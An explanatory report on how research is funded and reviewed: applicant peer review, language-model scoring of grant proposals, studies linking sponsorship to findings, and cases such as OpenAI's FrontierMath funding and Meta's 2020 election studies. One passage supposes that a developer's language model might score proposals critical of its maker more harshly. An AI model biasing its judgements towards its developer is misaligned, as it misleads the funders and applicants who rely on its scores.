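Researchers decline about nine in ten of UKRI's requests to review proposals, according to a personal communication quoted in *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026). In distributed peer review, applicants must review some of the other applications, so the supply of reviewers grows with the number of applicants.

Astronomers developed the method to allocate telescope time. ALMA, an observatory in Chile, receives about 1,700 proposals in each round. Its expert panelists used to read about 100 proposals each. Since 2021, ALMA has asked applicant teams to supply reviewers, who rank proposals in sets of ten. It automatically rejects a team's proposal if the team's reviewer doesn't finish.

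*Distributed Peer Review at ALMA* (Carpenter and Corvillón, 2026) compared review by panels with review by applicants, using more than 20,000 proposals. The broad patterns in who ranked well were similar. Applicants disagreed with each other about as much as panel members had before they met, and discussion only partly reduced the panels' disagreement. Reviewers rated 10% of the applicants' written reviews as low quality. ALMA began hiding applicants' names when it switched to review by applicants, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of who did the reviewing.

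The Volkswagen Foundation in Germany ran a cleaner test on actual grants, in which both the applicants and a panel reviewed the same 140 proposals in the humanities and cultural studies. *Applicants as reviewers* reports that the applicants recommended ten proposals and the panel recommended eleven, but only three were on both lists. If both groups had chosen at random, they would have agreed on fewer than one proposal on average.

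The small overlap doesn't show that the panel was right. The evaluators repeatedly resampled the applicants' reviews and found that only about half of the ten winners would have won again. They didn't report the same calculation for the panel. Eight of the applicants' ten choices had reached the panel's final stage, so the two groups agreed much more about which proposals were strong than about which were the best.

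The applicants took six weeks, compared with 13 to 14 weeks for the panel route, according to Social Science Space (2025), but the total work went up. RoRI, a research institute that studies research funding, evaluated the trial with the foundation. Its *Democratising funding evaluation can slash the time it takes to deliver* reports that the average reviewer spent about 60% less time reviewing, but each proposal received at least three times as much attention in total. The method is therefore faster for the funder but moves much of the work onto researchers, most of whom don't win a grant.

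UKRI's first trial cut the time from deadline to decision by 53–65%, or about three months. Wonkhe's *Metascience comes of age* notes that this figure is from a single funding call. UKRI's median decision time for applicant-led proposals was 195 days in 2025–26, and it aims to reduce that to 90 days by 2030–31, according to Times Higher Education's *UKRI to accelerate research grant funding decisions* (2026).

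UKRI now has applicants review one another's proposals in a field close to AI safety. Under *Transformative Sustainable AI Technologies* (2026), each applicant team reviews six to ten proposals in four weeks. To stop applicants from marking down their rivals, UKRI divides the proposals into two pools, and each team reviews only proposals from the other pool, which it isn't ranked against. No two teams review each other, and moderators can reject a team's proposal if the team gives low scores without justification. Applicants for time on Britain's public AI computers also review one another, with up to five reviews each, according to *Distributed peer review applicant and reviewer guidance*.

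If the Alignment Project had asked each of its 800 applicants to read eight of the 500-word expressions of interest, at 15 minutes each, every applicant would have spent two hours and every idea would have had eight readers within a week or two. The total of 1,600 hours would have been four times what it would take for two staff members to each read everything. But AISI would have spent much less of its own time, which was probably scarcer than the applicants' time.

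Full proposals would be harder. AI safety is a small field, and an applicant may have to show a detailed plan to the only other group that could carry it out first. UKRI forbids reviewers to copy ideas, but it can't stop them from being influenced by what they read. Its system also shows reviewers the applicants' names. Separate pools remove the incentive to mark down a direct rival, but they don't stop supporters of one approach to alignment from giving each other high marks.

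*Applicants as reviewers* says a funder must consider its "reduced direct influence" before adopting the method. When AI companies pay for the research, that is an advantage, because a company couldn't pick the winners, though it could still help write the criteria. The choice of winners would still reflect the applicants' views. If most applicants owed their careers to the same few donors, they might choose much as those donors would have.

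A funder can also combine reviews by applicants with an expert panel. In its £5 million Pioneer Awards, UKRI's biology council used applicants' reviews of each other's proposals to choose which ones a panel would read, according to UKRI's *Distributed Peer Review*. This would suit AI safety because the field's few experts could spend their time on a shortlist.

### Scores from language models

Some funders hope AI can do part of the reading. The Spanish foundation la Caixa uses language models to pick out proposals that look unlikely to succeed, which human experts then check quickly. Unusual proposals are most at risk, since a tired expert may just confirm the model's low score.

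In *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (2026), Thelwall, Pride and colleagues tested the idea on 2,267 real applications to EPSRC and Britain's social science council. UKRI required them to work offline in a secure system, so they used models small enough to run there. The best was Google's Gemma 3 27B. They had it score each application ten times with varied instructions, then averaged the scores.

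The table gives the average rank correlations, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship.

| Scores compared | Human with human | Model with human |
|---|---|---|
| Individual outside reviewers | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Individual panel members | 0.38 | 0.14 |

The model matched outside reviewers nearly as well as they matched each other, partly because the outside reviewers didn't agree much. It matched panel members much less well than they matched each other, but they had all seen the outside reviewers' scores and comments, which probably made them agree more. Given two applications, the model would pick the one with the higher average human score about 57–61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

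Gemma 3 was well behind the leading models when Thelwall and colleagues published, and it saw only two sections of each application. A newer model with the full text might do better. Thelwall and colleagues suggest using such scores to find weak proposals, replace one of several first-stage reviewers, or perhaps decide small or emergency grants. They didn't measure how much time any of this would save.

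UKRI's plans for changing grant assessment from October 2026 include a trial that compares AI judgements of past applications with the panels' decisions. For now, UKRI forbids reviewers in its AI technologies call from using AI to summarise or evaluate applications.

AI safety funders that used language models to score proposals would face a conflict of interest that funders of history or chemistry wouldn't. A model might score a proposal to expose flaws in its developer's products, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether its training had made it score that proposal more harshly. Funders could compare scores from several companies' models, or test a model with planted proposals that differ only in which company they criticise. Applicants would also learn to write proposals that the model scores highly. A language model trained on published papers might favour proposals that resemble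 them, which would be a problem in a field that wants new ideas.

### Funding people for longer

The other changes all concern how to choose a project. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) studied what happens when a funder instead chooses a person and mostly leaves her alone. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, an American charity, gives biologists renewable five-year appointments. It lets them change direction, reviews them leniently the first time, and gives those it drops time to wind down. The NIH's standard grants pay for specified projects, usually for three to five years, and a scientist whose project fails has less to show when she applies again.

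Azoulay and colleagues compared the institute's scientists with NIH-funded scientists who had won similar prizes early in their careers. The institute's scientists produced highly cited papers at a much higher rate. They also published more flops, and the keywords on their papers showed that they moved into new topics. We would expect this pattern if freedom led them to take more risks, so the study is better evidence on independence than one that only counted papers.

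But the institute didn't choose scientists at random, and its selectors may have spotted promise that their past prizes didn't reflect. The scientists also received more money and prestige, and the study can't fully separate the effects of these from the effect of greater freedom. Wang still calls the study the clearest evidence that a funding rule can produce more exceptional work.

Longer grants may not encourage riskier research unless researchers also have job security. In a survey experiment, US professors said how they would change their research if they received grants of different sizes and lengths. Longer grants increased willingness to take risks only among those with tenure. Many AI safety researchers work at nonprofits or on short contracts, so a three-year grant might leave them nearly as cautious as before.

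Whether a grant's holder can change her plans matters more than the grant's length, even in a field where results go out of date within months. A researcher with flexible money and a team in place can start testing a new model on the day it comes out, without waiting for a call for proposals or a funding decision. A researcher with a five-year plan and fixed milestones would be worse off than one who reapplied every year. In March 2020, many of the virologists waiting for permission to study COVID-19 already had grants but couldn't freely redirect them.

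## Statistical studies of who pays and what is found

According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, medical researchers have published hundreds of papers since the mid-1990s that compare studies with different funders to find out whether funders' interests affect findings. These papers cover many thousands of clinical trials. Medicine suits this method because most trial reports name their funders, and trials of similar drugs are often alike enough to combine.

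### Drug trials and their sponsors

The main summary of this work is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, which Andreas Lundh and four colleagues published in 2017 through Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence. They searched medical databases for papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other funders. They found 75, covering more than 8,000 trials, and pooled the figures where the papers reported them in the same way.

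They measured the gap as a risk ratio, the share of sponsored studies that favour the sponsor's product divided by the share of other studies that do. The ratio was 1.27 (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) for results on whether the treatment worked and 1.34 (1.19 to 1.51) for the studies' overall conclusions. So if 50 of every 100 independent studies favoured a product, about 63 of every 100 sponsored studies would report favourable results and 67 would draw favourable conclusions. They rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions. Only four papers compared findings on side effects, and their combined interval, 0.64 to 2.93, is too wide to show whether sponsored studies understate harms.

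The conclusions of sponsored studies also matched their results less often (risk ratio 0.83). A careful reader can catch this mismatch by comparing the two, but bias in the results themselves is harder to see, and the usual checks of study quality didn't reveal any.

Those checks cover whether researchers assigned patients to treatments at random, whether doctors could guess the next assignment, how many patients dropped out, and whether researchers left out some of the outcomes they had measured. The Cochrane team found no difference between sponsored and other studies on any of these. Sponsored studies did better on blinding, which means keeping patients and staff from knowing who gets which treatment. This isn't surprising, since companies have the money and experience to run trials well.

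Even a well-run trial can favor its sponsor through the question it is designed to answer. Suppose a company compares its new painkiller with an old one, given at a dose too low to work. The new drug will look better even if the company assigns patients at random, keeps everyone blinded, and reports every outcome honestly. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists the framing of questions first among the ways a sponsor can influence a study, ahead of design, conduct, analysis, selective reporting and "spin".

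The same pattern appears in reviews of existing studies. *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias, Study Sponsorship* examined reviews of whether artificially sweetened drinks affect weight. Three of the four reviews sponsored by sweetener companies had serious weaknesses, as did 20 of the 23 with no industry sponsor. But three of the four company-sponsored reviews had favourable results, compared with one of the 23. Four sponsored reviews are too few to make the exact ratio reliable, but the comparison shows that two groups of papers can be of similar quality and still largely disagree in their results.

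More recent and more prominent trials also tend to favour their sponsors. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* looked at 409 heavily cited trials with industry funding. Results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded by companies alone and 80% of those with other funders too. Trials that made their full protocols available were no less likely to favour the sponsor than those that didn't. These percentages overstate how often results favour sponsors in general, because doctors are more likely to cite a trial of a drug that works. The difference between 92% and 80% is more informative, though companies may choose to share the cost of trials they are less sure about.

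### The tobacco reviews

The widest gap comes from research on passive smoking. In *Why Review Articles on the Health-Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*, Barnes and Bero (1998) found 106 reviews from 1980 to 1995 and asked whether article quality, author affiliations or something else explained their different conclusions. According to BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions*, reviews by authors with tobacco industry affiliations were "88 times more likely" to conclude that passive smoking was harmless.

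Affiliated authors can hardly have been 88 times as likely as the others to call passive smoking harmless. Even if every affiliated author reached that conclusion, only about one in 88 of the others could have done so, which would be a single review at most. The 88 is almost certainly a ratio of odds, which can be much larger than a ratio of probabilities. For example, if 90% of affiliated authors and 10% of the others called passive smoking harmless, the odds would be nine to one in the first group and one to nine in the second. The odds ratio would be 81, but the affiliated authors would be only nine times as likely to reach that conclusion. That gap would still be far larger than any in the drug trials.

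Readers at the time had little chance of spotting it. Three quarters of the reviews didn't disclose their funders. Very few used a systematic method for choosing studies, and without one an author can usually pick studies that lead to the conclusion they want.

Barnes and Bero counted authors' affiliations, though, not payments for particular articles. Tobacco companies sought out scientists who already doubted that smoke was dangerous, so some of these authors may have written the same things without being paid.

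### Three explanations for the same gap

A gap between sponsored and independent studies can arise from biased conduct, selective publication or the choice of question, and the size of the gap doesn't tell us which. Suppose researchers run 100 independent trials, half of which favour the drug, and publish them all. A company could produce the 63% that the Cochrane figure implies in any of these ways:

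- Biased conduct. The company runs 100 similar trials, and choices in design or analysis turn 13 of the 50 failures into apparent successes. It publishes 63 favourable trials out of 100.
- Selective publication. The company runs 100 similar trials honestly but withholds 21 of the 50 failures. The literature then contains 50 favourable trials out of 79, which is also 63%.
- Choice of question. The company tests only drugs or comparisons that it expects to succeed 63% of the time, and then conducts and publishes every trial honestly.

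A firm's choice of what to study can be good practice. A firm that knows its own drugs may drop the unpromising ones before an expensive trial, which benefits patients. The choice becomes a bias when the firm tests its drug against a weak competitor, or when nobody funds the studies it would rather avoid. The Cochrane team wrote that sponsorship "leads to" more favourable findings, which is a stronger claim than their comparison can support, because nobody assigned sponsors to trials at random. But they also had evidence that drug selection alone does not easily explain, since testing a better drug doesn't make a study's conclusions more favourable than its results justify.

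Each explanation has a different remedy. A public register of trials exposes missing results but doesn't fix a comparison designed to favor one side. Independent analysts can correct a biased analysis, but they can't supply the results of studies that nobody commissioned.

Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) give examples of all three from technology research in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*. On conduct, they cite a study of crowd-sourced fact-checking at Twitter, which measured how much less people shared a false post after a correction appeared. Most of the sharing had already happened by then, so measuring total sharing would have made the corrections look much less effective. On publication, they know of no paper by Facebook reporting that an attempt to reduce hate speech failed, although the company has presumably made many attempts. On the choice of question,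 they note that Google, Facebook and Twitter have all backed research on nudging users not to share misinformation, which directs attention to users' behaviour and away from the platforms' design.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues chose these examples to support an argument, so the examples show that such things happen but not how often. Innocent explanations are also plausible, since few organisations publish their failures and a company can test a warning label far more easily than a redesign of its whole product.

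Tobacco companies used their funding to influence which questions researchers studied. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) describes the industry's Council for Tobacco Research, which by 1986 claimed to have spent over $130 million and produced nearly 2,600 papers. Much of the science was good, so a quality check would have found little wrong with many of the papers. But most of the money went to subjects other than tobacco's effects on health, and the people in charge of it, often lawyers, refused proposals that acknowledged the dangers of smoking. They preferred to fund work that blamed lung cancer on something else, such as keeping pet birds.

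### Company money in computer science departments

*The Grey Hoodie Project* uses this history to ask whether technology companies have the same influence over AI research. For the paper, a computer scientist at Toronto and a researcher at Harvard Medical School looked up the tenure-track computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. They used websites and published CVs to record whether each had ever won a grant or award from any of 14 companies, including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI.

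Abdalla and Abdalla could establish the funding of 149 professors, of whom 77 (52%) had taken money from at least one of the companies. Among professors who had published at least one paper on AI ethics since 2015, 19 of 33 (58%) had taken such money. When Abdalla and Abdalla also counted past jobs, internships and support during graduate school, 32 of the 33 ethics researchers had some financial tie.

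These percentages leave out everyone with too little information online, including 16 of the 49 ethics researchers. The true figure would be 39% if none of those 16 had company grants and 71% if all of them did. The pair also treat a 2005 prize for computer graphics the same as a current grant for research on AI ethics. The four universities are among the richest and best connected in the world, so the figures are weak evidence about other universities.

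The paper's own tables present a more serious problem for the tobacco comparison. Among all professors who worked on AI, 48 out of 83 had taken company money, which is 58%, the same share as among ethics researchers. If companies were mainly trying to win over their critics, we would expect them to fund ethics researchers more often than other AI researchers, and at these four universities they didn't. The numbers fit a simpler explanation, that technology companies fund AI researchers because they want AI research and people to hire. But with only 33 ethics researchers, the study could have missed a moderate difference in either direction. The equal shares also don't show what the companies got in return for their money.

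Abdalla and Abdalla concede much of this. They don't claim that technology companies intend to influence academics, and say they couldn't prove it, because the proof against tobacco companies came from documents that lawsuits forced those companies to release. They accept that most people think technology companies have done more good than harm, and that harm from an algorithm is harder to demonstrate than a death from cancer. They chose the comparison with tobacco partly because it provokes disgust. Academics who read early drafts had insisted that peer review would protect them from bias, and Abdalla and Abdalla found that readers thought harder about the problem once someone mentioned tobacco.

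Another difference is that an AI company can often fix the faults it finds, whereas a cigarette company couldn't make its product safe and so gained nothing from evidence of danger. The AI company may still not want anyone to publish those faults.

Medical journals had peer review throughout the period in which sponsored trials favoured their sponsors, which is a good reason not to rely on peer review to prevent funding bias.

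### Counting grants and counting employers

Later studies of AI research have used far larger samples, and their results depend on what they count. Gnewuch, Ruas and two colleagues (2025) counted grants for *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*. They extracted the funders from the acknowledgements of 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022. They classified the common funders by hand as companies or not, and used software to match the rarer names.

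The share of papers that acknowledged company money rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. From 2018 to 2022, companies funded about 10% of papers, and public or nonprofit bodies funded 51%. Of the company-funded papers, 12% were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of those with none. Acknowledgements give only a minimum for company funding, because researchers at companies such as Google rarely acknowledge their salaries. The sample also omits NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, because the study's team couldn't match it in their database.

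In *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, Bosten and Kleinberg (2025) used software to identify authors' company affiliations in papers on natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text. Of 58,687 papers, 28% had at least one author at a company. The share stayed below a quarter from 2002 to 2018, then rose to a peak of 36% in 2022.

Between 2018 and 2022, companies funded about 11% of language research by Gnewuch and Ruas' count, and had staff on more than a quarter of it by another measure. Both figures can be right, because the first counts funding and the second counts employment. A company employee may need her boss's approval to publish a paper, and she can lose her job over it. A professor with a company grant has tenure and her university's support, but may want another grant. Nine in ten of the papers with a company author also had an author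 from elsewhere. Neither method shows who chose the research question or who had final control over the draft.

Bosten and Kleinberg count every company affiliation as a conflict of interest, but they stress that having a conflict doesn't mean acting on it. They didn't compare the topics or findings of the two groups, but offered their data to anyone who wants to make the comparison. They also noticed that the Association for Computational Linguistics, which runs the field's main conferences, didn't require authors to declare conflicts of interest. This hardly matters when an author's employer is listed under her name, but readers may have no way to find out about a professor's consulting contract.

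### Which safety topics companies publish on

None of these counts separates safety research from the rest of AI. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) tried to do so in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI (AI that produces text or images) from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They used a keyword search and then a language model to pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, which the model sorted into eight categories. When a paper had authors from several institutions, they divided credit by each institution's share of the authors.

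Companies concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, while research on ethics and bias came mostly from universities. Strauss and his colleagues then searched titles and abstracts for words related to risks that arise once a product is in use, such as medical use, misinformation, persuasion and copyright. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers matched. The researchers conclude that AI companies "severely neglect" these risks, and blame commercial incentives and a preoccupation with catastrophes in the distant future.

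The 4% and 6% look small partly because they are shares of all generative AI papers, not just safety papers. They also combine topics whose shares differ widely. The table shows each topic's share of each group's total output, calculated from Strauss and colleagues' counts.

| Topic | University papers per 1,000 | Company papers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Medical use | 15 | 6 |
| Misinformation | 15 | 5 |
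| Finance | 10 | 6 |
| Advertising and hiring | 4 | 3 |
| Persuasion, flattery and similar behaviour | 4 | 4 |
| Audits and disclosure | 4 | 5 |
| Factual and coding errors | 8 | 16 |
| Copyright | 1 | 1 |

Companies published relatively little on medicine, misinformation and finance. They were about level with universities on persuasion, audits and copyright, although the numbers are tiny. Company researchers published twice as often as academics, in proportion to their output, on errors, including the invented facts known as hallucinations. This counts against the theory that companies avoid embarrassing topics, because hallucinations are a well-known and embarrassing fault of their products. It is consistent with the idea that companies study faults they can fix.

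The medical gap also has an ordinary explanation. Three of the six universities have medical schools, where researchers can work with doctors and patients, and AI companies don't. Similarly, a company that can retrain its own model is well placed to study alignment, while a university group often has to work with whatever the company lets it use. If each side studies what it is best equipped to study, their topics will differ even if neither is avoiding any subject.

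The small number of company papers on misinformation is the strongest evidence for Strauss and colleagues' view. Companies can see how people misuse their products and outsiders mostly can't, so we would expect companies to publish more on misinformation than universities do, but they publish a third as much. Companies may, however, do that research without publishing papers on it. Strauss and his colleagues left out system cards, the reports in which companies describe their tests of a new model, which often cover persuasion and misuse. They also found signs that Google DeepMind published fewer papers in 2024 than in 2023, perhaps to keep its work from competitors. Whether companies skip the research or keep it private, the effect on outside researchers and regulators is much the same.

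The university papers can't serve as an independent baseline either. Strauss and colleagues sorted papers by the authors' employers, so a Stanford paper that a company paid for counts as academic. Their university group includes MIT, Stanford and Berkeley, where *The Grey Hoodie Project* found that about half the computer science professors with known funding had taken company money. If company grants steer academics towards the same topics as company researchers, the comparison will understate the effect.

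The measurements are rough too. The search for medical papers looked for words such as "hospital" and "clinician", so it could miss a paper about AI advice to patients. The paper names three different OpenAI models as the one that did the sorting, and doesn't mention anyone checking the model's labels. Some of its totals are inconsistent. These faults probably don't account for a threefold gap, but they make the difference between 4% and 6% too small to rely on.

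Strauss and colleagues classified about 16% of companies' generative AI papers as safety and reliability research, compared with about 12% of universities' papers. People who worry about companies' choice of topics and people who praise companies for taking safety seriously can therefore both cite this paper. The researchers work for a project, funded by three foundations, that campaigns for AI companies to disclose more, and the paper ends by recommending more disclosure.

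### Ties that authors don't disclose

Comparing papers by funder requires knowing who the funders were. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) tested how far readers can rely on what authors declare. Social media research raises similar problems to AI safety research because researchers often need a company's data to study its product, and the two fields involve several of the same companies.

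One study covered 295 papers about social media from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and four related journals. The researchers searched public records on each of the 1,210 authors for grants from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, jobs at those companies, and papers coauthored with their employees. They checked the grants and jobs by hand. They counted a tie only if it was recent enough for the journal's rules to require disclosure, which meant within three to five years.

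At least 49% of the papers had a company tie, but only 20% mentioned one anywhere. Of the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie that the rules covered. The most common ties were papers written jointly with company staff, followed by grants.

Some of these ties are weak. Someone who wrote one paper with a Microsoft researcher four years ago and now studies Twitter has a tie under this definition, because Microsoft owns LinkedIn. That person may not have thought of it as a competing interest. The count also misses some ties. When Bak-Coleman and colleagues compared public records with the CVs of journal editors, the records showed only 14% of the years in which an editor had company funding.

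Editors and reviewers also had company ties. Editors with recent ties handled 35% of the papers that had an academic editor, and none of those ties appeared in the published articles. Of the 82 reviewers whom the journals named, 30% had a tie. Assuming that anonymous reviewers were similar, the team estimated that about 80% of the papers had a company tie through an author, editor or reviewer. That estimate depends on the named reviewers, who may not be typical. It also counts an editor's old grant the same as an author's current one, so it measures how small and connected the field is more than how much influence companies have.

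Only 21% of authors in the sample had a tie to a company, and a tenth of authors accounted for 79% of the support. But those with ties published more in these journals, and authors with six or more papers almost always had one. Company data may have helped them publish in *Science*, or companies may have sought out scientists who already published there. The selection models would predict this pattern, but it would also appear if companies simply liked to work with the best scientists.

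Bak-Coleman and colleagues then used the papers' reference lists to divide them into five topics. Company ties were about as common as expected in research on mental health, political behaviour and social networks. They were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation, and unusually rare in research on how platforms themselves spread content. The misinformation group had nearly twice as many papers as the platform group, but each received about half as many academic citations.

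That distribution would suit a company that wanted to blame its users, but it would also suit one that had no such aim and found it easier to help with an experiment on false headlines than to open up its algorithm. The team can't tell which motive applies, and they didn't compare what researchers with industry ties and independent researchers found when they studied the same question. They disclosed their own ties in detail, including a small Meta grant in 2018 and Microsoft money for a centre where two of them work, which suggests that researchers with no ties are hard to find in this field.

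### Whether funding predicts findings in AI safety

A limited search found no study that compares the findings of AI safety research by who paid for it, and so no figure comparable to Cochrane's 1.27. The studies above count company money, company authors, topics and undisclosed ties, but none tests whether favourable results in safety papers are related to funding.

The available evidence is opinion. For *Studying People to Study AI* (August 2026), researchers interviewed experts in AI safety and ethics about research on human subjects. Several doubted that company research was rigorous or neutral, and one of them, a policy manager at a nonprofit, paid for student fellowships at universities partly for that reason. Another expert pointed to the opposite prejudice, since many people in AI safety believe that much of the field's good work has come from outside traditional academia. People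 can be wrong about bias in their own field, as the academics who trusted peer review may have been.

A proper comparison would be harder than in medicine, because researchers would first have to decide what counts as a favourable result in an AI safety paper. The clearest cases are tests of a named company's model or of a safety method that a company sells. Researchers could sort those tests by whether the funding came from that company, a competitor or neither. The sweetener study also separated out competitors' funding, which is a useful check because a competitor's bias should run in the opposite direction.

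Such a study would also need about 210 papers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap the size of Cochrane's, between 50% and 63% favourable. If 42% of the supposedly independent papers had hidden company ties, as in the social media sample, and those papers were as favourable as the openly sponsored ones, the independent group would appear to be 56% favourable instead of 50%, and the study would need about 600 papers in each group. Strauss and colleagues found only 383 safety papers with a company author in more than five years, on every topic from privacy to law, and most of them didn't test a named product.

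An experiment could test for funder bias with a smaller sample than a study of published papers needs. An organiser could plant a hazard in a model, give that model to groups with different funders, and compare which groups find the hazard and how they describe it. Since every group would test the same model and report to the organiser, neither the choice of question nor selective publication could explain a difference between them. The experiment could detect only bias in how the groups test the model and report the results. Because the organiser would choose the hazard, it would miss any influence funders have over which hazards researchers look for.

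## Cases in which a funder or company shaped a study

Contracts, interviews and footnotes sometimes record what a company asked for and how the researchers responded, details that a statistical comparison of findings can't show. Three projects are well documented. OpenAI paid for a mathematics test and then announced its model's score on it. Meta let outside academics run experiments on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI let researchers from two nonprofits investigate an attack by its AI agents. The Meta studies are social media research, so they apply to AI safety only by analogy.

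Three cases can't show how common such influence is. They may also be better than average, because someone involved in each one described the terms in public, and a company that wanted to steer a study quietly wouldn't invite an observer.

### OpenAI and the FrontierMath benchmark

In November 2024, Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, released FrontierMath, a benchmark that compares AI models on a fixed set of very hard math problems. Epoch had paid mathematicians to write the problems, which it kept unpublished so that companies couldn't train their models on the answers. In December, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25% of the problems, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Around the same time, Epoch disclosed that OpenAI had supported the benchmark, but not that OpenAI owned the problems and had access to most of the solutions.

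In January 2025, critics on online forums objected that many of the mathematicians hadn't known who was paying for their work. Some people had assumed that nobody outside Epoch would have access to the problems. The critics also worried about how OpenAI might use the problems. A mathematician who wanted to help the public track dangerous progress might have refused to write problems that could help OpenAI speed up that progress.

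Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explained the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. Epoch could test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share them with anyone else. It also needed permission to name OpenAI publicly as the sponsor, which it requested before the November release and received in time for the o3 announcement. For about six weeks, readers of the benchmark paper therefore couldn't know that an AI company had paid for the benchmark.

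Epoch shared responsibility with OpenAI for this secrecy. The contract let Epoch tell the mathematicians that an AI company was sponsoring the work, but Epoch admitted that it hadn't done so systematically. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch wrote that it should have pushed harder for the right to be open about the partnership, The Decoder reported.

According to Besiroglu, OpenAI had also agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems. There is no public evidence that it broke this promise, but a company can gain from seeing a test without training on it. Suppose a company built 20 versions of a model, each of which would solve 25% of such problems in the long run, and tested them all on 250 problems. The scores would vary by a few points through luck, and the best would average about 30%. Announcing that version's score would overstate its ability without breaking the promise.

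Epoch's safeguard was to hold back the solutions to 50 of the 300 problems, though it was still finalising this set when it published its explanation. A model that had memorised the other answers would do far worse on those 50. But 50 problems are too few to reveal a smaller bias. A model that solves 25% of such problems overall would score between about 13% and 37% on a set of that size, 19 times out of 20.

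OpenAI's support also made the benchmark possible at this scale. Epoch had approached several potential funders before making the agreement, and OpenAI contributed technical expertise as well as money.

Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they start work, and to disclose both publicly. Epoch AI's *Funders* now lists its work with companies, including Google DeepMind, xAI and OpenAI. The OpenAI work includes two more FrontierMath projects in 2026, one of them an audit of the benchmark's data. Having several clients makes Epoch less dependent on OpenAI, but all three companies sell the models that Epoch measures. The list omits what each company paid and may leave out engagements worth less than $30,000. Epoch also discloses that it invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks, so it has a financial interest in the industry's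 success even when no company is paying it.

The case shows that a funder can restrict what researchers publish without changing the results. Epoch could report a bad score for o3, but for those six weeks it couldn't say who had paid for the test, which readers needed to know to judge the benchmark. NSF, by contrast, required grantees to name Open Philanthropy in their papers, and a company could easily adopt the same rule.

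### Meta and the 2020 election studies

The academics who worked with Meta avoided the most obvious conflict of interest by refusing its money. In August 2020 Facebook (2020), as Meta was then called, announced a study of how its platforms affected the coming election. Two professors, Joshua Tucker and Talia Stroud, chose 15 others to join them. Facebook promised that it would not pay the researchers or restrict their questions or conclusions. Tucker told the journalist Kurt Wagner (2020) that taking no money was crucial to the group's independence.

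The academics also negotiated strong rights over the research. Meta could reject a study design only if it was illegal, threatened users' privacy or wasn't feasible, according to *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*, by CSMaP, a research centre at New York University. Meta couldn't censor findings, and the lead academic authors had the final say over the text. Recipients of Tinker credits have far weaker rights because they need approval from the company that grants the credits before they can publish.

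Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, was an observer of the Meta 2020 US election research partnership. He attended 350 online meetings, conducted 41 interviews and had access to emails and drafts. In *Science*, he judged the studies rigorous, transparent and ethical but advised others not to copy the arrangement, because the academics had only "independence by permission". He discussed his criteria with Hendrix in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership* (2023).

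| Michael Wagner's criterion | What happened |
|---|---|
| The study doesn't rely wholly on the company's money | Meta paid for the study, though not for the academics' time |
| Researchers have the raw data | They checked code and watched Meta staff run it, but never held individual users' data |
| Researchers can learn from insiders how the platform works | They learned a great deal, but Meta staff may not have volunteered everything |
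| Researchers can guide the order of the work | Both sides agreed on the order, but Meta guided the choice |

The academics in this study refused pay from Meta, which made it harder for them to get the data. Academics who work with a social media company often become temporary employees, which gives them access to the raw data. These academics instead had to ask Meta's staff to run analyses for them. Refusing pay also favoured researchers at wealthy American universities, who could pay for their own assistants and press officers.

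Former Meta employees told Michael Wagner that the company's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to offer anything more. One team asked for data on who follows whom and didn't get it. After *Science* accepted the team's paper, one of the academics said it would have been nice to have that data, and a Meta researcher replied that the academics could have used it. Another team in the project was already working with that type of data. Wagner couldn't tell whether Meta had held something back or the two sides had misunderstood each other.

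The order of publication is just as hard to interpret. The project planned about 17 papers, and the first four, which appeared in July 2023, included the experiments that changed people's feeds. Meta's researchers had recommended finishing the experiments first and had told Michael Wagner that these papers were the least likely to find large effects. Many of the first headlines suggested that Facebook wasn't to blame for the state of American politics. But the experiments were also the easiest to analyse and the most likely to interest a leading journal, so a team with no stake in the outcome might have chosen the same order.

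Meta limited the research questions more directly. Some academics wanted to design new versions of the feed and test whether they reduced polarisation. Meta allowed experiments only with existing options, such as showing posts in chronological order, so the studies couldn't test whether a new design would have helped.

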